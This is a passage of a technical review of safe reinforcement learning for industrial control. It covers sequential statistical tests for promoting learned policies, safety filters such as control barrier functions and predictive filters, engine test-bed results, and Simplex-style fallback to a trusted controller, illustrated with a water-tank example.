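The test works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Let Y = X/w be the cost of a run scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the limit on the same scale, after subtracting the allowance for missing costs. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each run multiplies it by

1 + λ(m − Y).

The stake λ can depend on earlier runs but not on the current one. Runs with a cost below m increase the capital, and the others reduce it. If the candidate is unsafe, the bets lose or break even on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Dejavu promotes the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α.

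Suppose m = 0.05, λ = 0.5 and α = 3.75%, so the capital has to reach 26.7. If every run has Y = 0.02, the capital grows by 1.5% per run and reaches this level after 221 runs. A single run with Y = 0.5 would cut the capital by 22.5% and undo the gains from 17 runs with Y = 0.02.

Engineers can check the capital after every run and stop as soon as the candidate passes, because the guarantee covers the whole sequence of bets. With an ordinary fixed-size test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the risk of a false approval.

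### A budget for unlimited updates

Dejavu fixes a total error probability α for the plant's lifetime and divides it among the tests. In the simplest version, test number k, counting from zero, receives 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of α, so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each share equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), so the middle terms cancel and the full series of shares sums to 1.

With α = 7.5%, the first test is allowed a 3.75% probability of approving an unsafe policy, and the tenth is allowed 0.07%. The tenth test therefore needs a final capital of 1,467 instead of 26.7. Because the capital grows exponentially for a good candidate, this takes only about 2.2 times as many runs at the same growth rate.

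The full method wastes less data. When it rejects a candidate, it tests the next one on the same records and collects more only if necessary. When a candidate passes, the next test reuses its share of the allowed error probability. This is valid because a correct promotion uses up none of that probability, while an incorrect one already counts as the lifetime failure, so later errors can't add to the probability of failure.

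The guarantee also requires that the original incumbent be safe, or pass a test with its own error probability, and that engineers not use records or test results from the current incumbent to train or choose the candidate. The second requirement conflicts with the normal practice of calibrating a simulator on recent plant data, so engineers would have to keep separate records for the test.

### The three benchmarks

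Tangri and Calliess evaluated Dejavu on three simulated tasks. In each, a second simulator with different parameters stood in for the real plant. For the runner, the actuators in this second simulator were 10% to 30% stronger than in training. The total permitted error was 10%, including 2.5% for the original incumbent.

| Task | Source of cost | Cost limit ℓ | Average steps of "plant" data | Weight kept after clipping |
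|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 80% |
| Robot driving to a goal | Entering hazard zones | 8 | 8.65 million | 92% |
| Crossing a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid | Stepping on icy tiles | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 98% |

The data totals cover whole sequences of up to 50 tests. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu stayed within its permitted error and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but barely improved on the original policy. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the new test, because Dejavu's candidates were trained for millions of steps in a simulator, while the competing method's candidates learned only from plant data.

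A method that trained directly on the "plant" earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe policies. SPiDR, which trains cautiously across randomised simulators and deploys without a test, was safe and used no plant data in the reported runs. But Tangri and Calliess had tuned its caution for each task using trial runs on the "plant".

The last column of the table shows that the no-clipping assumption failed in all three tasks. If clipping removed 20% of the weight at every step, the runner's estimated cost could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because lost weight affects the estimate only at steps with a cost, and clipping removes the least weight at the early steps that count most. Still, the guarantee did not strictly apply to these experiments, and the evidence for safety comes from separate test runs of the deployed policies.

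The amount of data is the main practical obstacle. For the runner, w is about 272 and m about 0.018. Even a candidate that never incurred any cost would need at least 427 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. At the tank's 10 seconds per step, those runs would take 49 days, and the full 9.57 million steps would take three years.

### Incumbents that never vary their actions

Importance sampling can't be used with records from a conventional PID controller, because the controller always gives the same command in the same situation. If the candidate would choose a different command, the incumbent's probability of choosing it is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The records also contain no evidence about what that command would do. Fixed rules, such as those at the Darmstadt heating network, have the same problem.

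Engineers could add random noise to the incumbent's commands, but the recorded runs would help evaluate the candidate only if its commands stayed very close to the incumbent's. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ and the candidate uses the same noise around an average command that differs by δ. Over T steps, N recorded runs provide about as much information as N × exp(−Tδ²/σ²) runs of the candidate itself. With δ = 0.1σ, that equivalent number is 37% of N after 100 steps and 0.005% after 1,000.

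On the tank, noise of 0.001 m³/s would move the level by about half a centimetre per step. Over 100 steps, the candidate's commands could then differ from the incumbent's by about 0.0001 m³/s. When the level is 5 cm off, the gentle policy and the one that corrects the whole error at once differ by 0.005 m³/s, 50 times as much. The certificate would also cover only the candidate with its noise, so engineers couldn't remove the noise after approval.

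A cost model can reduce the variance of the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combined such a model with importance weights. In simulated tests of policy improvement, this method clearly outperformed plain importance sampling, which could not accept policies that differed too much from the incumbent. Tangri and Calliess decided against the method because it triples the range of the cost estimate, and their test would have to allow for that wider range even when the cost model is poor. The method also would not help with an incumbent that never varies its actions.

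### What the cost limit leaves out

The cost limit applies to an average, so it allows individual violations, and the runner's limit of 5 permits several unsafe steps in an average run. A much stricter limit would be closer to what a plant needs, but the test would take far longer. With ℓ = 0.01 and the runner's other settings, even a perfect candidate would need about 380,000 runs, or 120 years at 10 seconds per step.

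Discounting also gives little weight to late failures. With the benchmarks' discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy that kept the tank level safe for 1,000 steps (2.8 hours) and then left it unsafe forever would have a discounted cost of only 0.004. A policy with a slowly developing fault could therefore pass the test easily.

Raising γ would give later costs more weight, but it would also require longer recorded runs, which make the importance weights harder to control. If the plant keeps running after the recorded runs end, short runs require too large an allowance for the missing costs. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, this allowance is 36.6, far above any of the benchmark limits. The frozen-lake task could use 100-step runs because each attempt ends after 100 steps, leaving no later costs to allow for.

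The guarantee also assumes that the plant doesn't change and that its runs are independent. A continuously operated plant violates both assumptions, because its equipment wears and each day starts in the state where the previous day ended. Records from summer can't certify a heating controller for winter. Tangri and Calliess name both assumptions as limitations.

### Which plants suit which method

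Measured error bounds suit small machines that have sensors for all the important variables and that engineers can drive through many states. They work with any current controller, and the new one can behave very differently from it. Tests on old records suit processes with many short, similar runs, where the current controller already varies its actions and the new one differs from it only slightly. These tests work for plants with many state variables, as long as the records contain everything that either controller uses to choose its actions.

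| Plant | Measured error bound | Test on the incumbent's records |
|---|---|---|
| Motor, tank or small test rig | Practical, because engineers can set the starting state and try many commands | Possible if the incumbent varies its actions, but slower |
| Batch process with thousands of similar short runs | Difficult if important states have no sensor | Practical for small changes to a randomised controller |
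| Supervisory control of a heating network | Limited to conditions in the records | Possible if operators accept some random variation in the settings, but seasons break the assumptions |
| Large continuous process under PID control | Limited to conditions in the records | Not possible without adding noise, and very slow with it |

Randomisation suits supervisory control better than direct control of actuators, because supervisory control involves fewer decisions and so fewer ratios to multiply. The Darmstadt policy made 480 decisions a day, compared with 8,640 on the tank.

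For a large continuous process under PID control, records from the existing controller can show that a simulator is bad, since one prediction error above a claimed bound disproves that bound. The records can't certify a new controller that would take the plant into conditions they don't contain.

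## Can a safety filter keep a learned controller within limits?

At every control step, a safety filter checks the policy's action just before the plant receives it. Engineers can use this check instead of certifying the policy in advance.

### Correcting one action at a time

Most filters follow the same scheme:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter uses a model of the plant to work out which commands keep the next state inside an invariant set, for every disturbance in a stated range.
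3. If the proposed command is among them, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest command that is.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter is independent of the policy. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without redoing the filter's proof.

On the water tank, the whole range from 0.5 to 2.0 m is invariant if the model is exact. Suppose the level is 1.95 m and the policy requests the full 0.04 m³/s. Demand could be as low as 0.01 m³/s, and the level would then rise to 1.95 + 5(0.04 − 0.01) = 2.10 m. The largest safe inflow u satisfies 1.95 + 5(u − 0.01) = 2.0, so the filter sends 0.02 m³/s to the valve. The same calculation at other levels gives these limits:

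| Level (m) | Smallest permitted inflow (m³/s) | Largest permitted inflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.65 to 1.85 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.90 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1.95 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.01 |

Suppose the valve passes 20% more water than the model predicts. The command of 0.02 m³/s then produces an inflow of 0.024 m³/s and the level can reach 2.02 m, so the filter has approved a command that can break the limit. To allow for this error, the filter must require 1.2u ≤ 0.02, which lowers the largest permitted command to 0.0167 m³/s.

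The tank is easy because a short argument gives its invariant set. For more complicated plants, engineers mostly use one of three constructions.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b(x) is positive when the state x is inside the invariant set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

b(next state) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. Inside the set, the condition makes b(next state) at least b(x) − α(b(x)), which is never negative. The plant therefore stays in the set for one step, and the same argument applies at the next.

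The choice of α determines how quickly the plant may approach the edge. For the tank's upper limit, we can use b = 2.0 − h and α(b) = ab. With a = 1, the level may reach the limit in one step, and the filter again permits 0.02 m³/s at 1.95 m. With a = 0.5, the level may cover at most half the remaining distance in one step, so it can rise only to 1.975 m and the filter permits 0.015 m³/s.

With the faulty valve, the stricter setting delays the violation but does not prevent it. If the policy keeps requesting full inflow and demand stays at 0.01 m³/s, the level rises from 1.95 to 1.99 m, then to 2.006 m, and settles near 2.017 m.

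With several actuators, finding the nearest permitted command takes a small optimisation. The filter minimises ‖u − u_π‖², where u_π is the policy's command, subject to the barrier condition. In continuous time, many plants have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and the condition becomes

∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)).

This constraint is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. If the tank had two inlet valves and the policy requested flows of 0.03 and 0.01 m³/s at a level of 1.95 m, the total would have to fall by 0.02 m³/s. The nearest permitted pair is 0.02 and 0 m³/s, which reduces each flow by 0.01 m³/s.

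The difficult part is finding b. Suppose new inflow reaches the tank one step after the command. The level is 1.80 m, the last command was 0.04 m³/s, and the policy requests 0.04 m³/s again. With b = 2.0 − h, the filter accepts the request, because the next level will be at most 1.95 m whatever the filter does now. One step later, the filter can no longer stop the second 0.04 m³/s from raising the level to 2.10 m.

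A valid barrier function for the delayed tank has to include the last command q:

b = 2.0 − [h + 5(q − 0.01)].

With this function, the filter cuts the second request to 0.02 m³/s while the level is still 1.80 m. For a plant with dozens of interacting states, nobody can find b by inspection. According to *Back to Base*, constructing barrier functions for general nonlinear systems with limited actuators and uncertain dynamics is still an open problem.

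### Predictive safety filters

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a short plan that starts with a command as close as possible to the policy's, stays within every limit, and ends in a small terminal set that is invariant under some simple controller. As in model predictive control, the filter applies only the first command and then plans again. This approach avoids constructing a large invariant set.

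If the model is exact and a plan exists now, the filter will also have a plan at the next step, because it can drop the command it has just applied and add one from the terminal controller at the end.

For the tank, the terminal set could be 1.0 to 1.4 m, where the gentle policy from earlier sections keeps the level. Assume that demand stays at 0.01 m³/s, the worst case for an overflow. With the valve shut, the level then falls by 5 cm per step. From 1.95 m, the length of the plan decides how much the filter can permit:

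| Commands in the plan | Largest permitted first command (m³/s) |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0 |
| 10 or fewer | No plan reaches the terminal set |

A plan of 13 commands therefore recovers the exact answer from a terminal set that covers only 40 cm of the tank's range. Shortening the plan makes the filter more cautious than necessary and eventually leaves it with no plan.

This version assumes that demand follows a single course. Robust versions tighten the limits along the plan, so that the real plant stays within the original limits when a disturbance pushes it away from the plan. Schoellig and colleagues also describe a simpler related method called model predictive shielding, which only simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state. If the backup policy would keep the plant safe, the learned action is applied. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

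### Precomputed safe sets

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest invariant set in advance. The calculation starts with the states that break a limit. It then adds every state from which no command can keep the plant out of that group under the worst disturbance, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the invariant set.

This method can also show that a plant has no safe controller. With the 0.02 m³/s pump from the first section, the tank's level can fall by 5 cm per step even at full inflow. The first round would remove levels below 0.55 m, the second those below 0.60 m, and so on until no levels were left.

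The program does this on a grid of states, so the curse of dimensionality limits it just as it limits other kinds of reachability analysis. Schoellig and colleagues note that once the result has been computed, using it takes little computation, because the filter only looks up a stored value.

Some methods approximate the largest safe set without computing it on a grid. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned backup policy that steers a simulated vehicle into a small base set. The states from which it succeeds within three seconds covered 98.18% of the safe points found by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. That comparison used a two-dimensional grid, so it doesn't show how much a similar method would miss on a larger system.

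In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026), Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues use model predictive control offline to compute which combinations of state and action are feasible. During training and operation, the filter projects each action onto this stored set instead of solving a planning problem.

### The engine test bed

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed hardware evidence in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*. They trained a policy directly on a single-cylinder research engine, without a simulator, so the trial doesn't test transfer, but it shows what a filter can do on real equipment when the policy starts out untrained.

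The engine ran in a mode where compression alone ignites the fuel. Hot gas left over from one cycle affects the next, which makes combustion hard to predict. A bad command can make the engine misfire, or raise the pressure fast enough to damage it. In each cycle, the policy set how much exhaust gas to trap and how long to inject gasoline and ethanol.

Bedei and colleagues built the filter from measurements because they had no sufficiently accurate model. A program started at a safe operating point and moved the commands outwards in fixed directions until the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. The process is random, so the program averaged the distances at which this happened. It kept separate limits for different kinds of preceding cycle. The measurements covered 68,000 cycles, or about an hour and a half at 1,500 revolutions per minute.

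During training, the filter compared each command with the limits in the nearest measured directions. It moved any command that exceeded those limits back towards the safe starting point. The corrected command was therefore not always the nearest safe one, but this method needs very little computation. The policy also received a penalty that grew with the size of the correction.

In one class of operating conditions, the filter replaced 88.5% of the policy's commands early in training. The share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and to 12.9% after 27,000. Training levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, which took roughly two hours including pauses.

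The filter did not prevent every violation. Bedei and colleagues had added a tolerance beyond the measured limits so that the policy could learn from small violations. After training, the policy exceeded the pressure-rise limit of 5 bar per degree of crank rotation in 19 cycles of a test run, by 0.61 bar per degree on average. An existing neural-network controller exceeded it in 330 cycles, by 1.18 on average, but followed the load slightly more accurately. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the existing controller could not take the limit into account.

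In a second experiment, the policy learned to use more ethanol. This took it into conditions that the measurements didn't cover, so the team switched the filter off and relied on slow changes and less random exploration. Violations in the test runs fell from 159 to 4 over 120,000 cycles. The starting policy had produced only 19 violations in the earlier test, so the counts evidently vary a great deal between tests. Bedei and colleagues do not explain the increase.

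### Other equipment

A filter did much worse on a robot arm. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), researchers attached 6.8 kg of weights to a seven-joint arm that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Ordinary model predictive control kept the arm safe in 30% of runs, a conventional safety filter in 40%, and the researchers' own method, which puts the safety constraint inside the planner, in 80%.

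Schäfer and colleagues report safe exploration on a nonlinear hardware rig with one degree of freedom. This is a useful test of the method on real equipment, but a precomputed set is easiest to obtain for a rig with only one degree of freedom.

Filter tests on process plants are still mostly simulated. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests a filter on a simulation of a standard system of four connected water tanks. The proposed commands came from a conventional linear controller with random noise added, so the test provides little evidence of how the filter would work with a learned policy.

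### Can a filter keep up with the plant?

The filter has to finish within each control period, and these periods differ by a factor of more than a million:

| Controller | Time between commands |
|---|---|
| Plasma shape at the TCV tokamak | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Planner for the robot arm | 50 milliseconds |
| Engine test bed | 80 milliseconds |
| Water tank | 10 seconds |
| Darmstadt heating network | 3 minutes |

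On the engine, measurement, policy, filter and data transfer together had to fit into only 13 of the 80 milliseconds. The policy ran on a small computer that could not guarantee its response time. Bedei and colleagues therefore put the filter on a separate real-time unit, which could still act if the policy's command arrived late.

A barrier filter solves one small optimisation per step and a stored safe set needs only a lookup, so either could suit a fast plant. A predictive filter has to compute a whole sequence of commands. For TCV's 19 coil circuits, a 13-step plan would cover only 1.3 milliseconds, and the filter would have to compute its 247 commands in 0.1 milliseconds. On the heating network, a 13-step plan would cover 39 minutes, and the filter would have three minutes to compute it.

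Methods that rely on a precomputed set are fast enough in operation, but they are the hardest to prepare for a tokamak. If each of the 92 measurements at TCV counted as a state variable, a grid with just two points per variable would have about 5 × 10²⁷ points.

A filter has more time to compute if it sits above a fast local loop. The robot arm's planner ran 20 times a second, while a simple controller beneath it tracked the planned motion 1,000 times a second. Another option is to replace the online calculation with something faster. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses model predictive control to set safe bounds during training, then a filter that needs less computation in operation. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to output the correction directly. The network is fast, but its guarantee holds only up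 to the network's learning errors.

### Training with the filter in place

Adding a filter changes how the controlled plant behaves. Suppose a heating policy learns in simulation to overheat the storage tank before an expensive hour. If a filter prevents this on the real plant, the expensive hour begins with less stored heat than in any training run, and the policy may respond badly.

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work to argue that engineers should include the filter in training. A policy trained without one may depend on unsafe states or actions, and can become inefficient or fail once a filter blocks them. In three simulated tasks, they found that training with a filter gave results as good as training without one, or better. This supports their advice, but a test on a plant would have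 to compare policies trained with and without the filter, with the same filter running in both cases.

A policy trained with a safety filter needs a reason to avoid unsafe requests. If the filter silently corrects every bad command, a tank policy can keep requesting 0.04 m³/s at 1.95 m without losing any reward. On the engine, the penalty gave the policy such a reason, but it still requested excessive commands 12.9% of the time after 27,000 cycles.

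### Filters learned from data

When engineers have no reliable model, they can learn one along with the filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, Dyna-SAuR, that starts from some initial data and a definition of failure. It trains a group of neural-network models and treats their predictions as reliable only where their combined uncertainty is low. The filter then learns to avoid both failures and regions where the predictions are unreliable.

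For each state, the filter outputs a flat boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and it moves any forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. On the tank, this boundary would be a single upper or lower limit on the inflow. The policy trains under the filter and collects new data, which makes the models reliable in a larger region, so the next filter can permit more actions.

In simulations of a cart-pole and a walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the competing methods. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once per repetition. A method without a safety mechanism earned more reward in both tasks. Dyna-SAuR counts a state as safe if the system can avoid failure with high probability over a limited time, which is a weaker condition than requiring the state to belong to an invariant set.

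In 2024, Gronauer and Haider combined a group of learned models with a predictive filter that needs only offline data from a safe controller. An operating plant could supply such data from its existing controller, but a cautious filter would then keep the learned controller out of conditions that the existing one avoids.

### When the model is wrong

The tank's faulty valve showed how a small model error can make a filter approve an unsafe command. A more realistic case is the simulated salt-cooled nuclear reactor in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025), where a learned policy chooses the power target and schedules pump maintenance. A separate algorithm called a reference governor, in effect a safety filter for setpoints, enforces the operating limits. It checks each power target on a fast approximate model and changes the target if the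 model predicts a violation.

The limits were minimum flows through two pumps and a maximum temperature of 890 K at the outlet of a heat exchanger. In one demonstration, the requested power would have made the outlet too hot, so the governor changed the target. But the approximate model slightly underestimated the temperature while the power was changing. When Lim and colleagues ran the changed target on a detailed simulator that stood in for the plant, the temperature still exceeded the limit.

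Engineers can add a margin for such errors, based on the error bounds from the previous section if those bounds hold under the new policy. The margin restricts the controller's actions somewhat. On the tank at 1.95 m, allowing for a valve that passes 50% too much would cut the permitted command from 0.02 to 0.0133 m³/s.

Lim and colleagues also use measurements to correct their approximate model during operation. This can reduce persistent errors, but an update made after a fast power change is too late to prevent a violation during that change.

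A margin covers only disturbances within the assumed range. If customers stopped drawing water, the filter would still permit an inflow of 0.01 m³/s at a level of 2.00 m, and the level would rise by 5 cm in the next step. The tank therefore still needs its independent float switch. A later section covers whether a filter can count as protection under industrial safety rules.

### When the measurements are wrong

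Filters also need accurate information about the plant's state. Suppose the real level is 1.95 m but the gauge reads 1.90 m. The filter then permits 0.03 m³/s, and the level can reach 2.05 m even though the model is exact. If engineers know that the gauge can read up to 5 cm too low, they can lower the limit in the filter's calculation by 5 cm. The filter then permits only 0.02 m³/s, which is correct for the real level.

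Most plants have states that no sensor measures, so software has to estimate them. On the engine, the policy needed the load each cycle produced, but waiting for the end of the expansion stroke would have left too little time. Bedei and colleagues assumed that combustion was over 50 degrees after the piston passed its highest point and calculated the rest of the pressure curve from there. If the fuel burned later than that, the estimate would be wrong. A filter that used the estimate would need a margin for this error as well as for the errors in its limits.

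### When no command passes the check

The filter's optimisation may have no solution. Suppose the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 5 cm in either direction. If the real level is 2.00 m and the gauge reads 2.05 m, the filter must allow for a level of 2.10 m. Even with the valve shut, a level of 2.10 m might fall only to 2.05 m by the next step, so no command passes the check.

Soft constraints let the filter choose a command even in this situation. It may exceed a limit by some amount ε, but the optimisation adds a penalty of λ₁ε + λ₂ε². Schoellig and colleagues explain that for convex problems, which include quadratic programs, a large enough λ₁ makes the filter exceed a limit only when no command can satisfy every limit. On the tank, the filter would shut the valve, and the real level would fall to 1.95 m or lower.

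Sometimes the plant has no safe command. If the valve passes 30% less than modelled, full inflow is 0.028 m³/s. At a level of 0.50 m and a demand of 0.03 m³/s, the level then drops by 1 cm per step. A filter with soft constraints would open the valve fully, which slows the fall but can't stop it. Engineers can switch to another controller when the filter finds no solution, as the next section explains, but that wouldn't get more water through this valve.

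### What the filter costs in performance

A filter that blocks safe actions leaves part of the plant's capacity unused. The barrier filter with a = 0.5 permits 0.015 m³/s at 1.95 m, although 0.02 m³/s would be safe if the model were exact. *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning from MPC Guidance to Learned Regulators* reports that fixed filters often make policies too cautious and hinder learning. It proposes a second learned component that adjusts the filter's settings during operation.

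Oh and Nguyen (2025) respond that a filter need not lower the best achievable performance. If the filter blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest invariant set, it leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged. The best safe policy therefore remains available during training, and no filtered policy can outperform it, because the filter makes every policy safe. So Oh and Nguyen recommend training and operating with the most permissive filter available.

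A filter can also improve performance when the original policy is poor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), adding a predictive filter to a learned planner for a drifting car cut average heading error by 41.7% and average sideways error by 26%, but made speed tracking slightly worse.

The argument for a permissive filter depends on an accurate model and on training that finds the best policy. A permissive filter lets the plant run up to its limits, where even a small error causes a violation. On the tank, the most permissive filter allows the inflow of 0.02 m³/s that caused the overflow when the valve was faulty. The filter that prevents the overflow cuts that inflow by a sixth, even when the valve is working correctly.

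## When should control go back to a conventional controller?

A safety filter changes individual commands but leaves the learned policy in control. Engineers can also switch the plant to a conventional controller until the problem has passed. This fallback controller has to take over early enough to prevent a failure, but not so early that the policy rarely runs.

### The Simplex architecture

Most switching schemes derive from the Simplex architecture, a 1990s design for upgrading industrial control software while it runs. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had stopped production and the line manager would not risk another.

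Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them. If they upgrade a majority, any bug in the new version wins the vote. Simplex uses two different controllers instead:

- an advanced controller, which performs better but which nobody has verified (here, the learned policy);
- a trusted controller, simple enough to verify;
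- a decision module, also verified, which selects the controller that drives the plant.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the trusted controller doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the trusted controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The Boeing 777 has a full second controller. According to Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), this second controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the 777's more complex normal controller should stay within the conditions those laws can handle.

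Sha and his colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum and invited audiences to put bugs into its controller while it was running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied Simplex to a vapour-deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

### The recoverable set

The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still keep the plant within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as a set of states within all the limits that is invariant under the trusted controller, meaning that if the plant starts in the set, this controller keeps it there forever.

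In the water tank example, the trusted controller is the gentle policy, which corrects half the error at each step. It shuts the valve above 1.4 m and opens it fully below 1.0 m. If the model is exact, every level from 0.5 to 2.0 m is therefore recoverable.

The switch must still happen before the level reaches 2.0 m. With full inflow and the lowest demand, the level rises by 0.15 m in one 10-second step. If the decision module checks the level once per step, a policy left in control at 1.94 m could raise it to 2.09 m before the next check. The switch must therefore happen at 2.0 − 0.15 = 1.85 m. By the same argument, the lower threshold is 0.65 m.

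The policy's range shrinks if the trusted controller reacts late or if engineers can prove only part of the recoverable set:

| Situation | Levels at which the policy may run |
|---|---|
| Exact model, one check per step | 0.65 to 1.85 m |
| The proof covers only 0.5 to 1.9 m, like the Lyapunov set found earlier | 0.65 to 1.75 m |
| New inflow arrives one step after the command | 0.80 to 1.70 m |

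Because of the delay, the policy can add two steps of inflow to the tank after the last check it passes, so the margin doubles to 0.30 m.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to recover some of this lost range. They prove that each trusted controller is stable in a small region, then use reachability analysis to add states from which the controller reaches that region. During operation, the decision module combines the stored results that apply to current conditions and can choose among several trusted controllers. They tested the method on a real wheeled robot, where it protected a path-following policy trained by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

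A decision module can also check the proposed command, as Sha recommends. When the tank level is 1.90 m, a request for 0.02 m³/s can raise it to at most 1.95 m, so the policy may continue. A request for 0.04 m³/s could raise it to 2.05 m, so the trusted controller takes over. A safety filter makes the same check but would only reduce the second request to 0.03 m³/s.

The guarantee depends on equipment and software that can fail. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure changes the plant's dynamics, so the original design may no longer work. The tank's worn pump is one such failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the trusted controller and the decision module must run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share with the policy could remove the protection.

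In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) deal with such crashes by running the neural network and the safety functions in separate partitions of one chip. They tested this on a rotary pendulum and a small rover.

### What can trigger the switch?

A state limit is the only trigger that follows directly from the recoverable set. Engineers can add other triggers that warn earlier or detect different faults.

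| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State limit | The plant is close to leaving the recoverable set | Poor control inside the limits, and any error in the sensor it relies on | Lost performance near the limit |
| Prediction error | The plant no longer responds as the model predicts | A constant sensor offset, or a bad policy on an accurately modelled plant | Handover during harmless disturbances |
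| Unfamiliar inputs | Measurements unlike the training data | Bad decisions on familiar measurements | Loss of the policy for a whole season or product grade |
| Actuator saturation | The controller has no more capacity to correct an error | Harmful commands between the limits | Handover during normal large corrections |
| Missed deadline | A late or missing command | A wrong command that arrives on time | A brief, unnecessary handover |

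Suppose a meter measures the tank's demand and the tank starts to leak 0.005 m³/s. The level then ends each step 2.5 cm below the prediction, which a prediction monitor can detect. The monitor can't detect a gauge that always reads 5 cm too high, because the measured changes in level are still correct.

A delay makes the tank's one-step policy swing 5 cm either side of the setpoint. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would miss the delay because every level in that swing is common in training. Nesti and colleagues list this kind of monitor, and estimates of the network's uncertainty, as future work. They use a state limit for their pendulum and an envelope for their rover that can restrict its speed and distance from obstacles.

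Saturation alone is a poor trigger for switching controllers. The gentle policy saturates the valve whenever the error exceeds 20 cm, and a replacement controller would be limited by the same valve.

Missed deadlines are easier to act on. Neural networks often run on hardware and operating systems designed for good average speed, so their response times vary. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority so a slow advanced controller can't delay it.

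Even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent switches to the trusted controller. A monitor that fires wrongly in 0.1% of checks would do so about 8.6 times a day on the tank. If the trusted controller then ran the plant for half an hour each time, the policy would be out of use for about four hours a day. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most isolated alarms, but it would delay the switch by 20 seconds, during which the level can rise by 0.30 m. That delay may be acceptable for a prediction monitor if the level limit still triggers a switch immediately.

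### Repeated switching

Suppose demand is 0.01 m³/s, the policy keeps commanding full inflow, and it regains control as soon as the level is back at 1.85 m. The level rises to 2.00 m in one step, the trusted controller shuts the valve, and three steps later the level is at 1.85 m again. The valve therefore opens and shuts every 40 seconds.

Hysteresis uses different thresholds for taking control from the policy and returning it. If the policy regains control of the tank only at 1.40 m, the cycle takes 160 seconds. This reduces valve wear but doesn't stop a policy that always drives the level toward the limit. Engineers could also lock the policy out after, say, three handovers in an hour until someone has found the cause.

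Alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each would stabilise it alone. Each controller reduces its own Lyapunov function, but may raise the other's. One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps each controller running long enough to offset any increase caused by the switch. If a switch can at most triple the value of the active controller's Lyapunov function and each step halves it, two steps are enough, because 3 × ¼ is less than 1.

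*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden switches by using a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. But Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out and hold the plant in a state that neither controller targets. In the tank example, suppose the trusted controller's weight rises linearly from 0 at 1.7 m to 1 at 2.0 m. If the policy commands full inflow, the trusted controller commands a closed valve and demand is 0.01 m³/s, the level settles at 1.925 m.

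### Handing over without a jump

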